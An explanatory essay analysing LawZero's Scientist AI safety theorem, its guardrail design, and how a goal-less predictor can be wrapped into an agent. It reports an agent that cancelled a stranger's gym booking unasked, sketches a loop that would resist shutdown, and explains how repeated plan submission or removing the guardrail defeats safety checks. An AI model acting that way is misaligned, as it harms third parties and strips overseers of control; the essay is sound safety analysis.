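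Reasoning may be part of the explanation. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that text-trained models were calibrated on mathematics when they answered immediately, but became underconfident when they reasoned step by step first. Because the models became underconfident, this effect can't explain all of the overconfidence in the other study. LawZero's Explainer could also harm calibration, even though the predictor judges each of its statements and the system averages over many explanations. LawZero could test this by scoring the direct answers and the averaged ones on the same questions, and reporting the safety questions separately.

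## What does the 2026 safety theorem prove?

Calibration tests and average scores can miss the few errors that matter most. In their 2026 safety argument, Bengio and colleagues therefore try to put an upper limit on the probability that training produces a predictor whose errors add up to a disaster. Their central result, Theorem 5.26, sets this limit at the product of two numbers. The proof is correct and takes only a few lines. But nobody has measured either number, so the argument's strength depends on the reasons for expecting their product to be small.

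### What makes a predictor dangerous

In one of the paper's examples, a Scientist AI checks every reply a mental-health chatbot drafts, and the scaffold sends the reply only if the predictor rates its risk as low enough. The designers must first specify a harmful event, H, such as severe psychological harm to 100 users who were healthy at the start. Other examples of H in the paper are an AI system escaping human oversight, perhaps by copying itself to an outside server, and a concentration of money, computing power or political influence in a single actor.

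The theorem covers one harmful event at a time. A developer worried about 1,000 events would have to add up 1,000 limits, and would have no limit for an unlisted event. Bengio and colleagues concede that defining harm well enough to withstand a determined search for loopholes would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human intentions. They think an imperfect definition is good enough for their purposes.

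The guardrail compares the probability of H if the scaffold releases an answer with its probability if the scaffold releases nothing. It does this in log-odds, where logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). For an answer *q* in context *c*, the predictor Q estimates the increase

logit Q(H | *c*, do(release *q*)) − logit Q(H | *c*, do(release nothing)),

and a decrease counts as zero. The guardrail withholds the answer if the increase is at least α. With α = 0.01, it withholds any answer that would raise the odds of H by about 1% or more.

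A second threshold, A_safe, applies to the whole deployment, including every answer the guardrail lets through. The risk that a predictor adds over that period is

logit Pₙ(H | do(use Q behind its guardrail)) − logit Pₙ(H | do(never release anything)),

again with a minimum of zero. A predictor is dangerous if this figure is above A_safe. Suppose A_safe is 0.69, which allows the deployment to double the odds of H, and the chance of H without any answers is 1%. A predictor that raises the chance to 1.5% is not dangerous by this definition, but one that raises it to 5% is, because it multiplies the odds by about five.

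The first formula uses the predictor's own estimates, Q, and the second uses the exact posterior, Pₙ. A predictor typically becomes dangerous by underestimating risks, so that its guardrail lets through replies it would have blocked if it had used Pₙ.

To avoid infinite log-odds, the paper replaces probabilities below some small cut-off with the cut-off itself. With a cut-off of one in a million, an increase from one in a billion to one in ten million would count as no change. Designers would have to set the cut-off extremely low for the worst disasters.

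### The theorem and its proof

The training loss measures how far a predictor's answers are from the posterior, and only the posterior has a loss of zero. Bengio and colleagues divide the possible losses into narrow intervals, such as 0.050 to 0.051. The predictors whose loss falls in one interval form a loss band.

Before training, the network has random weights. If someone drew an enormous number of such networks and sorted them into bands, some fraction of each band would be dangerous. **R_shell** is the largest of these fractions.

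Training may then increase the dangerous fraction of a band. **C_bad** is a limit on the factor by which it can do so, and it has to hold for every band at every step of training. The theorem states that at any step,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Suppose there are only three bands, with these figures after some amount of training:

| Loss band | Share of trained networks | Dangerous at random start, per million | Increase from training | Dangerous after training, per million |
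|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | 1 | × 1 | 1 |
| Middle | 30% | 4 | × 2 | 8 |
| Low | 60% | 2 | × 5 | 10 |

The true probability of a dangerous predictor is 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.6 × 10 = 8.5 per million. If these are the largest increases at any step, C_bad is 5. R_shell is 4 per million, so the theorem gives a limit of 5 × 4 = 20 per million. The limit is higher than the true figure because it multiplies the worst starting fraction by the worst increase, even though they come from different bands.

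The general proof repeats this sum. Write νₜ for the distribution of networks after *t* steps of training, ν₀ for the random networks at the start, and B for a band. Then

νₜ(dangerous) = Σ νₜ(dangerous | B) × νₜ(B)

≤ Σ C_bad × ν₀(dangerous | B) × νₜ(B)

≤ C_bad × R_shell × Σ νₜ(B) = C_bad × R_shell.

The first line splits the networks by band. The second uses the definition of C_bad. The third replaces each band's starting fraction with the largest one and uses the fact that the shares νₜ(B) add up to 1. The proof also assumes that training never reaches a kind of network that had no chance of appearing at the start.

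Bengio and colleagues call the theorem "algebraic" once the premise about C_bad is granted. The algebra would hold equally for a language model trained by reward, since it doesn't involve honesty, Bayesian posteriors or consequence-invariant training. Those features of the design matter because they are supposed to make the two factors small.

### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

The idea behind R_shell appeared earlier in LawZero's non-technical overview. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a persistent goal in a complex world requires many coordinated choices, each adapted to circumstances, and that a random network is very unlikely to produce them by chance. The network therefore starts without goals, and its target, the posterior, has none either. They see the difficulty as keeping training from introducing goals.

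The theorem concerns harms that need many errors, or very large ones. To harm 100 chatbot users gradually, a predictor would have to approve manipulative replies repeatedly, in many conversations, while keeping its other answers accurate enough to stay in the same loss band. Very few of the many ways to be wrong by a given amount would contribute to this harm.

Bengio and colleagues give a sense of scale. They suppose 100 critical replies for each of 100 users, so 10,000 judgments in all, and that 1% of the predictors in a band would make any given error. If the errors were independent, the fraction of predictors making all of them would be

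0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The 1% is only illustrative. The theorem does not assume that the errors are independent, because R_shell is the actual fraction of predictors that make the whole pattern of errors.

That caution matters because a network evaluates all 10,000 replies with the same weights and much the same concepts. Suppose one predictor in 1,000 treats "severe harm" as "harm that a user reports". Users who become dependent on the chatbot rarely complain, so this predictor approves all the manipulative replies. The dangerous fraction is then at least 10⁻³, even if the other 999 predictors reject every manipulative reply.

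With a 1% rate for each error, the probability of disaster can be as low as 10⁻²⁰⁰ or as high as 1%. It is 1% if one predictor in 100 makes every error and the other 99 make none. Between these extremes, the probability depends on how many independent mistakes the disaster requires. If each mistake has a 1% chance, the probability is 10⁻²⁰⁰ for 100 mistakes, 10⁻²⁰ for ten and 10⁻² for one.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) illustrates a similar ambiguity with the invented word "saferous", which means safe while some condition E holds and dangerous otherwise. If E holds throughout training but not at deployment, the same training can equally well produce a safe AI or a saferous one. A saferous AI's answers would all go wrong together at deployment, because they depend on the same condition. The example doesn't show how often networks learn such concepts, and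 most of them are more complicated than plain safety. "Harm that a user reports" is more worrying because it is simple and natural to learn.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a systematic misreading aligned with H would be dangerous, but they expect it to be rare because it would tend to conflict with other data. For example, clinic records describing patients who had never complained to the company would expose the chatbot predictor's mistake. Without such records, there is much less reason to expect the misreading to be rare.

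The paper also argues that a predictor that is wrong about many things has a higher loss, and so falls in a different band, than one with a few scattered errors. Training could then move networks out of that band. Theorem 5.26 doesn't account for this, because R_shell is the largest dangerous fraction in any band, including those that training has left. R_shell would even increase if misreading "severe harm" always produced about the same loss, because the dangerous predictors would then be concentrated in one band. A sharper result in Appendix B weights each band by the share of trained networks in it, so it does account for training moving networks out of a bad band.

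A developer could also reduce the damage from a shared mistake by supplementing the predictor with varied and partially independent controls, as Lu and Bengio recommend. For the chatbot, clinicians could regularly interview users, for example. A second predictor trained on the same data would add less protection, since it might misread "severe harm" in the same way.

### What training could add

Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad to be small because LawZero's training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. Training could concentrate on the few dangerous predictors in a band only if the features it is sensitive to, such as how steeply the loss changes around a network, happened to indicate which networks are dangerous.

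The theorem doesn't rule out such accidents. Training can still favour a network for being capable, coherent or a good fit to the data, and any of these traits might happen to correlate with danger. This could occur in the chatbot example, where "harm that a user reports" is probably easier to learn than "harm" because reports leave records. If training tends to find easily learned concepts first, it will produce predictors with the wrong concept more often than chance would, without selecting for what happens to the users.

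The formal premise (Requirement 5.23) is only that C_bad is finite, which is a very weak condition. A dangerous fraction can't rise above 100%, so if it starts at 10⁻³⁰, training can increase it by a factor of at most 10³⁰. With a limited number of bands, C_bad therefore always has some finite value.

Suppose that R_shell is 10⁻³⁰ and that training raises the dangerous share of that band to 10%. Then C_bad is at least 10²⁹, which is finite, and the theorem gives a limit of

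10²⁹ × 10⁻³⁰ = 10%.

This limit is correct but useless for judging whether the training method is safe, because the theorem holds even if the method produces a dangerous predictor one time in ten. Only separate evidence about C_bad could distinguish a safe method from a dangerous one.

If R_shell is very small, the limit stays low even if training makes dangerous predictors much more common within their band. At an R_shell of 10⁻³⁰, a ten-billion-fold increase would raise the limit only to 10⁻²⁰. If R_shell were anywhere near 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, almost no accidental correlation could raise the limit enough to matter. But if shared mistakes put R_shell at 10⁻³, a hundredfold increase would bring the limit to 10%.

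### Do random networks tell us about trained ones?

One objection is that random networks are incompetent. A network that can't answer simple questions about medicine also can't carry out a plan over months of conversations, so the rarity of such plans among random networks is weak evidence that they are rare among trained ones.

Loss bands are meant to answer this objection. The theorem compares a trained predictor with random networks that happen to have the same loss, not with typical random networks. In the lowest bands, these are networks that by luck predict as well as a fully trained one.

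This makes the comparison fairer but almost impossible to carry out. Nobody could draw enough random networks to find even one whose loss matches a good predictor's, let alone count how many such networks would be dangerous. By comparison, someone who answered 1,000 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would get them all right about once in 10³⁰¹ attempts.

It is also hard to guess what these lucky networks would be like. They might be accurate through a huge number of unrelated accidents, in which case their errors would be nearly independent and R_shell would be tiny. But trained networks reuse a limited set of concepts, so training might then increase the dangerous fraction enormously. Alternatively, the lucky networks might also rely on shared concepts, because a few good concepts are more likely to arise by chance than a million separate coincidences. C_bad might then be small, but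 R_shell would be larger because one bad concept could cause many errors at once.

The product could be small in either case, for instance if accurate networks almost always learn the right concept of harm. But it isn't valid to combine the tiny R_shell from the first case with the small C_bad from the second.

### The geometric argument

Appendix B gives a more precise argument that dangerous predictors should be rare within a band. In the simplest version, the predictors in a band are points on the surface of a sphere with the posterior at its centre. Each dimension corresponds roughly to one question on which a predictor can be wrong. The points are equally far from the posterior because the predictors have similar losses, but their errors lie in different directions.

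Suppose the sphere has 1,000 dimensions, and harm depends on errors in ten of them. If the errors fall in a random direction, those ten dimensions contain 1% of the total squared error on average. Suppose a predictor becomes dangerous only when they contain 10%. In general, write *d* for the number of dimensions, *m* for the number that matter for harm, *r* for *m*/*d*, and *v* for the threshold. The dangerous fraction is then at most

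exp(−(*d*/2) × D), where D = *v* ln(*v*/*r*) + (1 − *v*) ln((1 − *v*)/(1 − *r*)).

With *r* = 0.01 and *v* = 0.1, D is about 0.1445. Multiplying by 500 gives 72.2, so the fraction is at most e⁻⁷²·², or about 4 × 10⁻³².

Three corrections can increase this figure: many different patterns of error may lead to harm, the random starting networks may not be spread evenly over the sphere, and the features that training detects may favour dangerous networks. Bengio and colleagues expect the first and third corrections to depend on the number of harmful errors, *m*, and not on the far larger number of dimensions. If each of them multiplied the fraction by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, the limit would still be 2 × 10⁻²³. If each multiplied it by e⁴⁰, the limit would be above 100% and therefore useless.

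The second correction might even help. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a dangerous error requires the predictor to put the probability of harm below a small threshold. A network whose estimates start near 50% is far from that threshold, so such errors are rarer at the start than they would be under an even spread. However, LawZero's guardrail compares the estimated probability of harm with and without a reply. If both estimates were 50%, the estimated increase in risk would be zero and the guardrail would let the reply through.

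According to the paper, the rarity comes from the high dimension of the space of predictors. The formula supports this only if the threshold stays high as the number of dimensions grows. In the example, a threshold of 10% means the ten harmful errors have ten times the squared size of ordinary errors, so each is about three times as large as usual. The table applies the same formula to other cases, and its first three rows keep that tenfold ratio.

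| Dimensions | Dimensions that matter for harm | Threshold | Limit on the dangerous fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 10% | 4 × 10⁻³² |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.01% | 3 × 10⁻³¹ |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1% | 9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 1 |

Making the space a thousand times larger hardly changes the limit. Reducing the number of independent errors from ten to one raises the limit to almost one in 1,000, close to the figure for the predictor that misread "severe harm". So the geometric argument doesn't remove the problem of shared mistakes. If dangerous errors don't need to be larger than ordinary ones, as in the last row, the formula gives no protection.

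A real loss band is not a perfect sphere, because in some directions, called flat directions, a predictor can change its answers a great deal with hardly any effect on its loss. The band therefore contains many more predictors with large errors in flat directions than in steep ones. Bengio and colleagues state that if harmful errors lie along flat directions, harmful predictors may not be rare.

There are reasons to worry that they do. A question's effect on the loss depends on its weight in training and on whether the data would show that an answer is wrong. For the chatbot, the important questions concern slow psychological changes that few people record. LawZero's minimum weight for safety questions helps only if that weight isn't spread over too many questions.

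### Safety in the limit

Appendix A gives a simpler result for readers who doubt the premise about C_bad. As training continues, the predictor's answers approach the posterior, so a guardrail that uses the predictor behaves more and more like one that uses the posterior. If a system with the exact posterior would stay within A_safe, the trained system will do so in the limit.

This argument doesn't need random networks or loss bands. It requires that the predictor approaches the posterior, which is the assumption behind epistemic caution, and that the posterior is safe to use with the guardrail. It is easier to assess because it has fewer premises, but it doesn't establish when a system becomes safe, and companies will deploy predictors after a finite amount of training. It also has a small technical gap. If an answer's risk is exactly at the guardrail's threshold, the guardrail could keep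 switching between releasing and withholding it, however accurate the estimates became.

Theorem 5.26 is meant to extend safety to every step of training, including when a network is capable but still far from the posterior. In practice, it needs the same assumption about the posterior. If the posterior added too much risk, the networks closest to it would normally be dangerous too. Nearly all the predictors in the lowest band could then be dangerous, which would put R_shell close to 1 and make the limit uninformative.

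### From one answer to a whole deployment

The guardrail checks one answer at a time, but A_safe limits the risk from all of them together. Suppose each of 1,000 chatbot replies raises the odds of severe harm by 1%, just under the guardrail's threshold. If the effects multiply, the odds rise by a factor of

1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 21,000.

The probability of a harm would then have risen from one in a million to about 2%, even though the guardrail had worked as intended every time and its estimates were perfectly accurate.

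Bengio and colleagues therefore add a separate assumption, called guardrail adequacy, that the exact posterior stays within A_safe over the whole deployment. They say somebody must check or assume this for each harmful event and each way of using the system. One solution they mention is a risk budget, under which a designer could let each reply raise the odds by at most 0.07%, so that 1,000 replies would not more than double them in total. The predictor would then have to estimate tiny changes in risk reliably, and a popular chatbot might use up its budget within minutes.

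A budget also requires a rule for how risks combine. One reply might encourage a user to confide in the chatbot before anyone else, and another might suggest taking a break from a critical friend. Each reply could be harmless alone, but together they could isolate the user. The guardrail can take earlier replies into account if the scaffold includes them in the context, which the paper makes optional.

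Experiments with existing agents suggest that adequacy cannot be assumed. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) compared several ways of giving an agent access to predictions, using four language models in two test environments. Giving the predictions a stronger role did not consistently improve safety. In one environment, the predictions changed the agents' actions in 88% to 95% of the cases measured, but improved safety in only 0% to 20%. When predictions constrained the agent's actions, one model's rate of following safety rules rose by 5.78 percentage points, but its task completion rate fell by 4.66 points.

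These predictors were not Scientist AIs, and an agent that only receives a prediction can ignore it, whereas LawZero's guardrail would block the action. Still, the results show that a warning can change an agent's behaviour without making it safer. A proof about the predictor would not cover how the agent responds to warnings.

### Harms outside the theorem

The theorem measures danger by the posterior, which can miss a real hazard, as it did with the failed backups. A predictor that approves harmful replies can therefore count as safe if nothing in the training data suggests that they are harmful. Conversely, if a predictor correctly predicted that a reply was harmless but the posterior rated it as harmful, approving it could count towards classifying that predictor as dangerous. If the prior gave too much weight to hostile theories, the theorem's measure of danger would also be distorted.

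Bengio and colleagues note that the theorem also does not cover people who deliberately misuse the system or design questions to trick it. This is a serious gap for a chatbot guardrail, since some users will rephrase their requests until one gets through. The theorem also excludes agents built on top of the predictor, and several Scientist AIs that affect one another. For example, two rival banks might publish forecasts from predictors that each satisfy the theorem, and each forecast could change the correct answer for the other.

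The argument also mostly doesn't cover harm from a single mistake. If one wrong answer about a dose could kill someone, the harm doesn't require the long chain of errors that would make a dangerous predictor rare. The designers could still choose that death as H, and the inequality would hold, but R_shell might be as large as the ordinary error rate.

When LawZero released the paper on 2 July 2026, it described the chance of training a dangerous system as "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions. That estimate comes from the informal case for a small R_shell and a small C_bad, not from the theorem. Bengio and colleagues write that neither quantity can be computed directly in practice, and that the case for a small R_shell has not been formally established for any specific scenario.

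LawZero also claimed that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Within the argument this is partly true, because a predictor that moved all the way to the posterior would become more accurate by LawZero's standard and, if the guardrail is adequate, safe. But designers still have to choose how useful the system should be, because a stricter guardrail withholds more answers. If they lower A_safe to allow less added risk, more predictors count as dangerous, which can increase R_shell and weaken the theorem's limit.

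### How to test it

Bengio and colleagues propose a way to show that the argument is wrong. Researchers would train many predictors from different random starts, sort them by loss, and try to provoke dangerous behaviour in those within a narrow band of loss. If many of these proved dangerous, the researchers could reject the claim that dangerous predictors are rare in that band. They could also check whether the features that training detects help predict which predictors are dangerous. If so, training might be favouring dangerous predictors, and C_bad could be large.

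Finding no dangerous predictors would prove much less. If none of 300 independently trained predictors turned out to be dangerous, researchers could be 95% confident that the true share was below 1%. Supporting a claim of one in a million would take about three million training runs, which is infeasible for a large model. Bengio and colleagues accept that such tests can refute the claim of rarity but can't certify it alone. They suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics that estimate how many states a system has at each level of energy, with loss in place of energy. One such method adds noise to the training steps so that the network moves among solutions with similar losses. Noise might also make training less likely to concentrate on dangerous networks, but they say this needs study.

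Researchers would also have to recognise a dangerous predictor, but the definition refers to the exact posterior, which nobody can compute for a realistic system. They could start with a small artificial world in which the posterior is computable, and train thousands of small networks to approximate it. To test for shared mistakes, they could leave the meaning of "harm" slightly ambiguous in the training data and count how many networks learned a reading that allowed every harmful action. If the errors were independent, almost no network would fail on all the actions. A failure rate near one in 1,000 would show that a shared mistake was enough to make a network fail on all of them.

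## Can any capable predictor be turned into an agent?

LawZero's theorem leaves out agents that people build on top of the predictor, and building one takes very little work. Suppose a bus company wants to win the contract to run a city's buses, and it can use a predictor that has no goals and answers honestly. A programmer at the company could write a program that works in four steps:

1. List some actions that the company could take next.
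2. For each action, ask the predictor how likely the company is to win the contract if it takes that action.
3. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
4. Record what happened and start again.

Apart from the predictor and the code that proposes and carries out actions, the whole program fits in six lines:

```
repeat until the city awards the contract:
    actions = propose_actions(situation)
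    for each action in actions:
        score[action] = predict("we win the contract", if_we_do = action)
    carry_out(the action with the highest score)
    situation = look_at_what_happened()
```

Suppose the predictor gives the company a 25% chance of winning the contract if it does nothing more, 35% if it cuts its price, 40% if it offers newer buses, and 65% if it leaks a forged safety report about its main rival. The program leaks the report because that option has the highest chance. All four predictions may be correct, and the predictor had no preference among them. Picking the largest number takes no intelligence, and the goal appears only in the words "we win the contract".

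The predictor does have to answer what-if questions, but LawZero's guardrail needs that ability anyway.

The program doesn't need clever suggestions either. If a bid involves ten decisions with four options each, there are about a million possible bids. The program can start with any of them, try every change to a single decision, and keep the one that most raises the predicted probability of winning. Each round takes 30 questions, one for each possible change. This method can miss the best bid, but it will usually improve on the first one.

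Bengio and colleagues argue that a system can reliably reach a very unlikely outcome only by following a signal of how close it is to that outcome, and that the predictor's training contains no such signal. This is a reason to doubt that training will produce a schemer. But once the predictor is in use, anyone who asks for that signal can get it from the predictor's answers.

### Doing what an expert would do

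Another programmer might skip the list of actions. Her program uses the predictor to predict what the country's best bid consultant would write to the transport office next, sends that message, adds the reply to the record, and repeats the process.

According to Bengio and colleagues, a good enough version of their predictor could in principle be used to write messages. For the beginning of any text and each possible next word, they define the statement that the text continues with that word. The probabilities of these statements are the ones an ordinary language model would compute. A program could pick a word at random according to these probabilities, add it to the text, and repeat until the message was complete.

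The goal is harder to find in this program than in the six-line loop, where an auditor can point to the words that state it. This program names only a consultant, and it will act on whatever aims such a consultant would have. If successful consultants mislead officials, the program will too, although nobody wrote that into the code.

Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a public version of the Scientist AI that would refuse questions about how agents behave. This restriction would block this method but not the loop, because "the company will win the contract" is an ordinary factual statement.

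### The precedent of language models

Developers have already turned text predictors into agents in much this way. A program gives a language model a text that starts with a task and a list of tools, and the model continues the text. When the model writes a command, the program runs it and adds the result to the text. Lu and Bengio describe a general move from chatbots that answer one question at a time to agents that receive a goal and work out how to reach it.

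One of their examples, reported by ABC News, involves a man in Australia who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class. He asked an AI agent whether it could move him up. The agent, an OpenClaw program that used Anthropic's Claude model, found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by removing the first person on the list, which moved the man up to third. He had not asked it to remove anyone and immediately told it to undo the change, but it couldn't restore the booking.

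Such cases show that people readily build agents from good predictors. They are weaker evidence that a short program is enough to turn a predictor into an agent, because developers had also trained these models with rewards, which makes them better at completing tasks. Someone with a copy of LawZero's predictor could also train it further with rewards. The resulting model might have goals of its own, and LawZero's arguments would no longer apply to it.

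### Does it help if a person carries out the plan?

Karnofsky thought the last step of the loop, taking the action, made a great difference. In the critique reprinted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he argued that a program that only calculates and displays the best action has no reason to deceive its user, and that describing it as "wanting" something is a category error. He wrote that in nearly all existing software, programmers can separate the calculation from the action and so can choose to leave the action out.

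In an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, Karnofsky sketched a program that predicts the outcome of every possible action, selects the one that best fits what the user wants, and ends with an instruction to report it (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Changing "report" to "carry out" would turn the tool into an agent.

Tallinn saw this as a source of instability because somebody could, perhaps by accident, connect the predictor to a "trivial 'master' program" with a measurable goal. In his example, the program repeatedly queries the predictor for data to send over the internet that would reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, then sends the data. When Tallinn asked whether adding such a program would be trivial, Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely", because a program that could only send data might achieve less than a well-funded person. Karnofsky also remarked that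 Google Maps doesn't drive your car unless you connect the two. He thought no reasonable person would be tempted to do that, but companies have since built cars that plan a route and drive it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute Karnofsky was criticising, replied in 2012 that displaying a plan has its own dangers. A person can reject a bad plan only if she understands it. If an AI proposes a DNA sequence and claims the resulting protein will cure cancer, people may be unable to check by hand how the protein will fold. If a chess program recommends moving a pawn, the full reason may be a search through billions of positions.

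The designers could require plans that people understand, but Yudkowsky expected that the AI would then choose its explanations for their effect on the reader, which would give it some reason to manipulate her. He repeated a commenter's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The AI, which can only display text, replies that he is certain to die soon. The patient gives up and takes his own life, which makes the prediction true and ends the disease at no cost.

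Karnofsky is right about plans that people can judge. The bus company's manager can refuse to leak a forged report, just as a reader can reject the plan in *Tools versus agents* to end suffering by killing everyone. But a person's approval adds almost no protection in the case of the DNA sequence, because a technician who makes a harmful protein on the AI's advice does the same damage as a machine that makes it automatically.

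LawZero's predictor can help with plans that nobody understands. The technician could ask how likely the protein is to harm a patient, and training would have given the predictor no reason to choose an answer that would influence her. Yudkowsky's objection about explanations therefore applies more strongly to Karnofsky's tool, which has to produce a persuasive summary. But the technician would then depend on an estimate for a plan selected by search, and search makes estimates less reliable.

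### Three claims

People who argue about predictors and agents often treat three separate claims as one:

| Claim | What it would mean for the bus company | What evidence bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor has goals. | The predictor changes its probabilities to bring about some outcome. | How developers trained the network, and tests of the finished network |
| The combined system has goals. | The program takes whichever action makes winning most likely. | The code around the predictor |
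| The combined system is dangerous. | The program harms rivals, officials or passengers to win the contract. | Its goal, its tools, the limits on it, and the predictor's accuracy |

The loop shows that a combined system can have a goal even if the predictor has none, so it isn't evidence against LawZero's claim about the predictor. But even a proof of that claim wouldn't make the bus company's program any safer.

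Having a goal doesn't make a system dangerous. A greenhouse controller that closes the windows when a weather predictor forecasts frost has a goal, but it can do little harm. Harm is also possible without a program that has a goal, since the manager could read the 65% and leak the forged report herself.

Bengio and colleagues argue only that their predictor is unlikely to have dangerous goals of its own. They write that their guarantees "do not preclude" using it in an agentic system, and they leave the safety of more capable agents built on it to future work.

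A goal in the code can also lead to behaviour that LawZero hopes to keep out of the predictor. Suppose the company has a 60% chance of winning if the program keeps running and 20% if the manager switches it off, and there is a 30% chance that she will. The overall chance of winning is

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 48%.

If one of the proposed actions would prevent the manager from switching the program off, the predictor will correctly give it 60%, and the loop will choose it. An accurate predictor and code that picks the highest number are enough to make the program resist being switched off, even though it has no desire to survive.

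### What search does to estimates

So far the predictor's answers have been correct. Now suppose that the program compares 1,000 bids, each with a real chance of exactly 50%, and that the predictor's estimates contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. About two-thirds of the estimates then fall between 40% and 60%. The program takes the bid with the highest estimate, which will be one that the predictor happened to overrate. On average, the highest of 1,000 such errors is 3.24 standard deviations above zero, so the winning bid scores about

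0.5 + 3.24 × 0.1 ≈ 0.82.

Its real chance is still 50%. The gap grows with the number of bids, even though the predictor is no less accurate than before:

| Bids compared | Average score of the best-looking bid | Its real chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 65% | 50% |
| 100 | 75% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 89% | 50% |

Real bids differ in quality, so a search usually finds a better one. If the real chances also varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best-looking of 1,000 bids would score about 96% and have a real chance of about 73%. That bid would be about 23 points better than average, but its score would overstate its real chance by another 23 points.

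Searches also favour plans whose outcomes the predictor estimates poorly. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 bids are so unusual that the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points. The highest estimate among these ten is about 87% on average, compared with 82% among the 990 ordinary bids. The program will often choose an unusual bid only because the predictor's estimate of it was unreliable.

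Selection also biases estimates of harm, but it favours underestimates. Suppose each of 1,000 plans has a 5% chance of causing serious harm, the guardrail blocks any plan whose estimated risk is above 2%, and the errors in its estimates have a standard deviation of one percentage point. A single plan gets through only if its risk is underestimated by at least three standard deviations, which has about a 1 in 740 chance. If the program submits all 1,000 plans, there is a 74% chance that at least one gets through. The program then carries out that plan, which is on record as approved by the guardrail.

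To bring the chance of a mistake back to one in 740 for the whole search, the designers would have to lower the limit from 2% to about 0.3%, which would also block many safe plans. They could instead limit how many plans the program may submit, or have a second predictor check the approved plan. If the second predictor's errors were independent of the first's, it would estimate that plan's risk at 5% on average and usually block it.

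In these calculations, an error is the gap between the network's answer and the right one. A program that used exact posterior probabilities, from a prior that fitted the world, would not have this problem. Plans that scored 82% would succeed about 82% of the time, however many plans it compared, because each score would already take full account of the data. LawZero is therefore right to aim for these probabilities, but a real network only approximates them.

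### Agency in readable code

LawZero accepts that people will want agents, and proposes a safer way to build them. In Lu and Bengio's design, people set the goal, the limits of the agent's authority, the harms they won't accept, the risk thresholds, and the decisions that need human approval. The scaffold makes plans and proposes actions. Another layer of code, called the harness, controls the agent's information, tools and permissions. Before any consequential action, the predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms and how uncertain they are. The harness can then allow the action, add safeguards, request a new plan, refer the decision to a person, or switch to a safe fallback.

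Their example is an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital accepts at most a 1% chance of interrupting its emergency service. The scaffold proposes to patch every computer at noon. The predictor gives a 95% chance that the patch will fix the flaw and a 4% chance that it will interrupt the service, so the harness blocks the plan. The scaffold then proposes to patch one computer at night, the predictor puts the risk at 0.3%, and the harness allows it. If the predictor were too uncertain to support a figure that low, the harness would refer the decision to a person.

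Blocking an agent's action can itself be unsafe. If the guardrail stops the patch halfway, half the hospital's computers may be left offline. Bengio and colleagues therefore say an agent needs a cautious default action or policy to use when the proposed action looks riskier. For the hospital, that might mean restoring the old software. Someone has to choose the default in advance for each kind of task.

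As with the choice between two self-fulfilling forecasts, the combined system is an agent, but people have chosen its goal and can read it. How much this helps depends on how well they state the goal, how much the code reveals, and whether the guardrail stays in place.

**Stating the goal.** The man on the gym's waiting list stated a harmless goal, and the agent achieved part of it by cancelling a stranger's reservation. A good predictor would have known that this would cost her a place, but that knowledge would have helped only if the guardrail had checked for harm to other customers, which the man would probably not have thought to list. A general rule against harming third parties would cover more cases. Bengio and colleagues suggest writing such rules in ordinary language and using a posterior that covers several readings of them. If the predictor assigned an 80% probability to the reading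 in which "harm" includes losing a place in a class, the guardrail would block the cancellation. The same caution might block the bus company from cutting its price, since a lower bid also harms its rival.

Anyone who reads the six-line loop can see that it is written to win the contract, but not that it will leak a forged report. In the same way, you can tell from a chess program's code that it is written to win, but not which moves it will play. A person could also read the proposed plan and stop the forgery then, but this is harder when a plan has thousands of steps that each look harmless.

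An auditor can learn even less from the code if another AI makes the proposals. Bengio and colleagues allow a scaffold to pass suggestions from an untrusted agent to the guardrail, and that agent might have hidden goals of its own. Readable code would still let the auditor check how many plans the agent may submit, which tools it can use, and who can change the limits.

The guardrail depends on code outside the predictor, and nothing in the predictor prevents a user from removing it. Bengio and colleagues say they don't intend to release the predictor without the guardrail, because doing so could lead to misuse. But someone who obtained a copy of the predictor's network could run it without the guardrail.

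Such a person could also reverse the guardrail. To block harmful actions, the guardrail has to estimate how harmful each action would be, and a program could use the same estimates to choose the most harmful action and carry it out. More accurate estimates therefore make the guardrail more protective, but they also make the predictor more dangerous without it.

### Who should hold such a predictor?

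A predictor that never lies and wants nothing would still help a dictator, a fraudster or a terrorist. Gwern notes that even a safe oracle that stays inside its box can be misused. Karnofsky made a similar point in his edited exchange with Tallinn. He called the tool he imagined "enormously dangerous" because it would help its user get whatever they wanted, and he worried more about a person using it to take over the world than about a program acting alone. He expected the first reckless and unethical person with such a tool to win, perhaps by using it to develop weapons. Tallinn added that such a person might also destroy the world by accident, through a bug in the program or an ambiguous question.

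Karnofsky thought his tool would be safe with a user who had good intentions, particularly one willing to let others impose checks and balances on him. Good intentions are hard to verify, but outsiders can see whether a developer has given others the power to stop it. They can't rely on a promise the developer is free to withdraw.

One option is to publish the network, so that outside researchers could test LawZero's claims directly and no single organisation would control the predictor. But anyone could then delete the guardrail or use rewards to train the network further, and nobody could recall the copies. Publication makes sense for small research models, whose predictions give a malicious user little help, but it would be reckless for a predictor that could plan better than any human expert.

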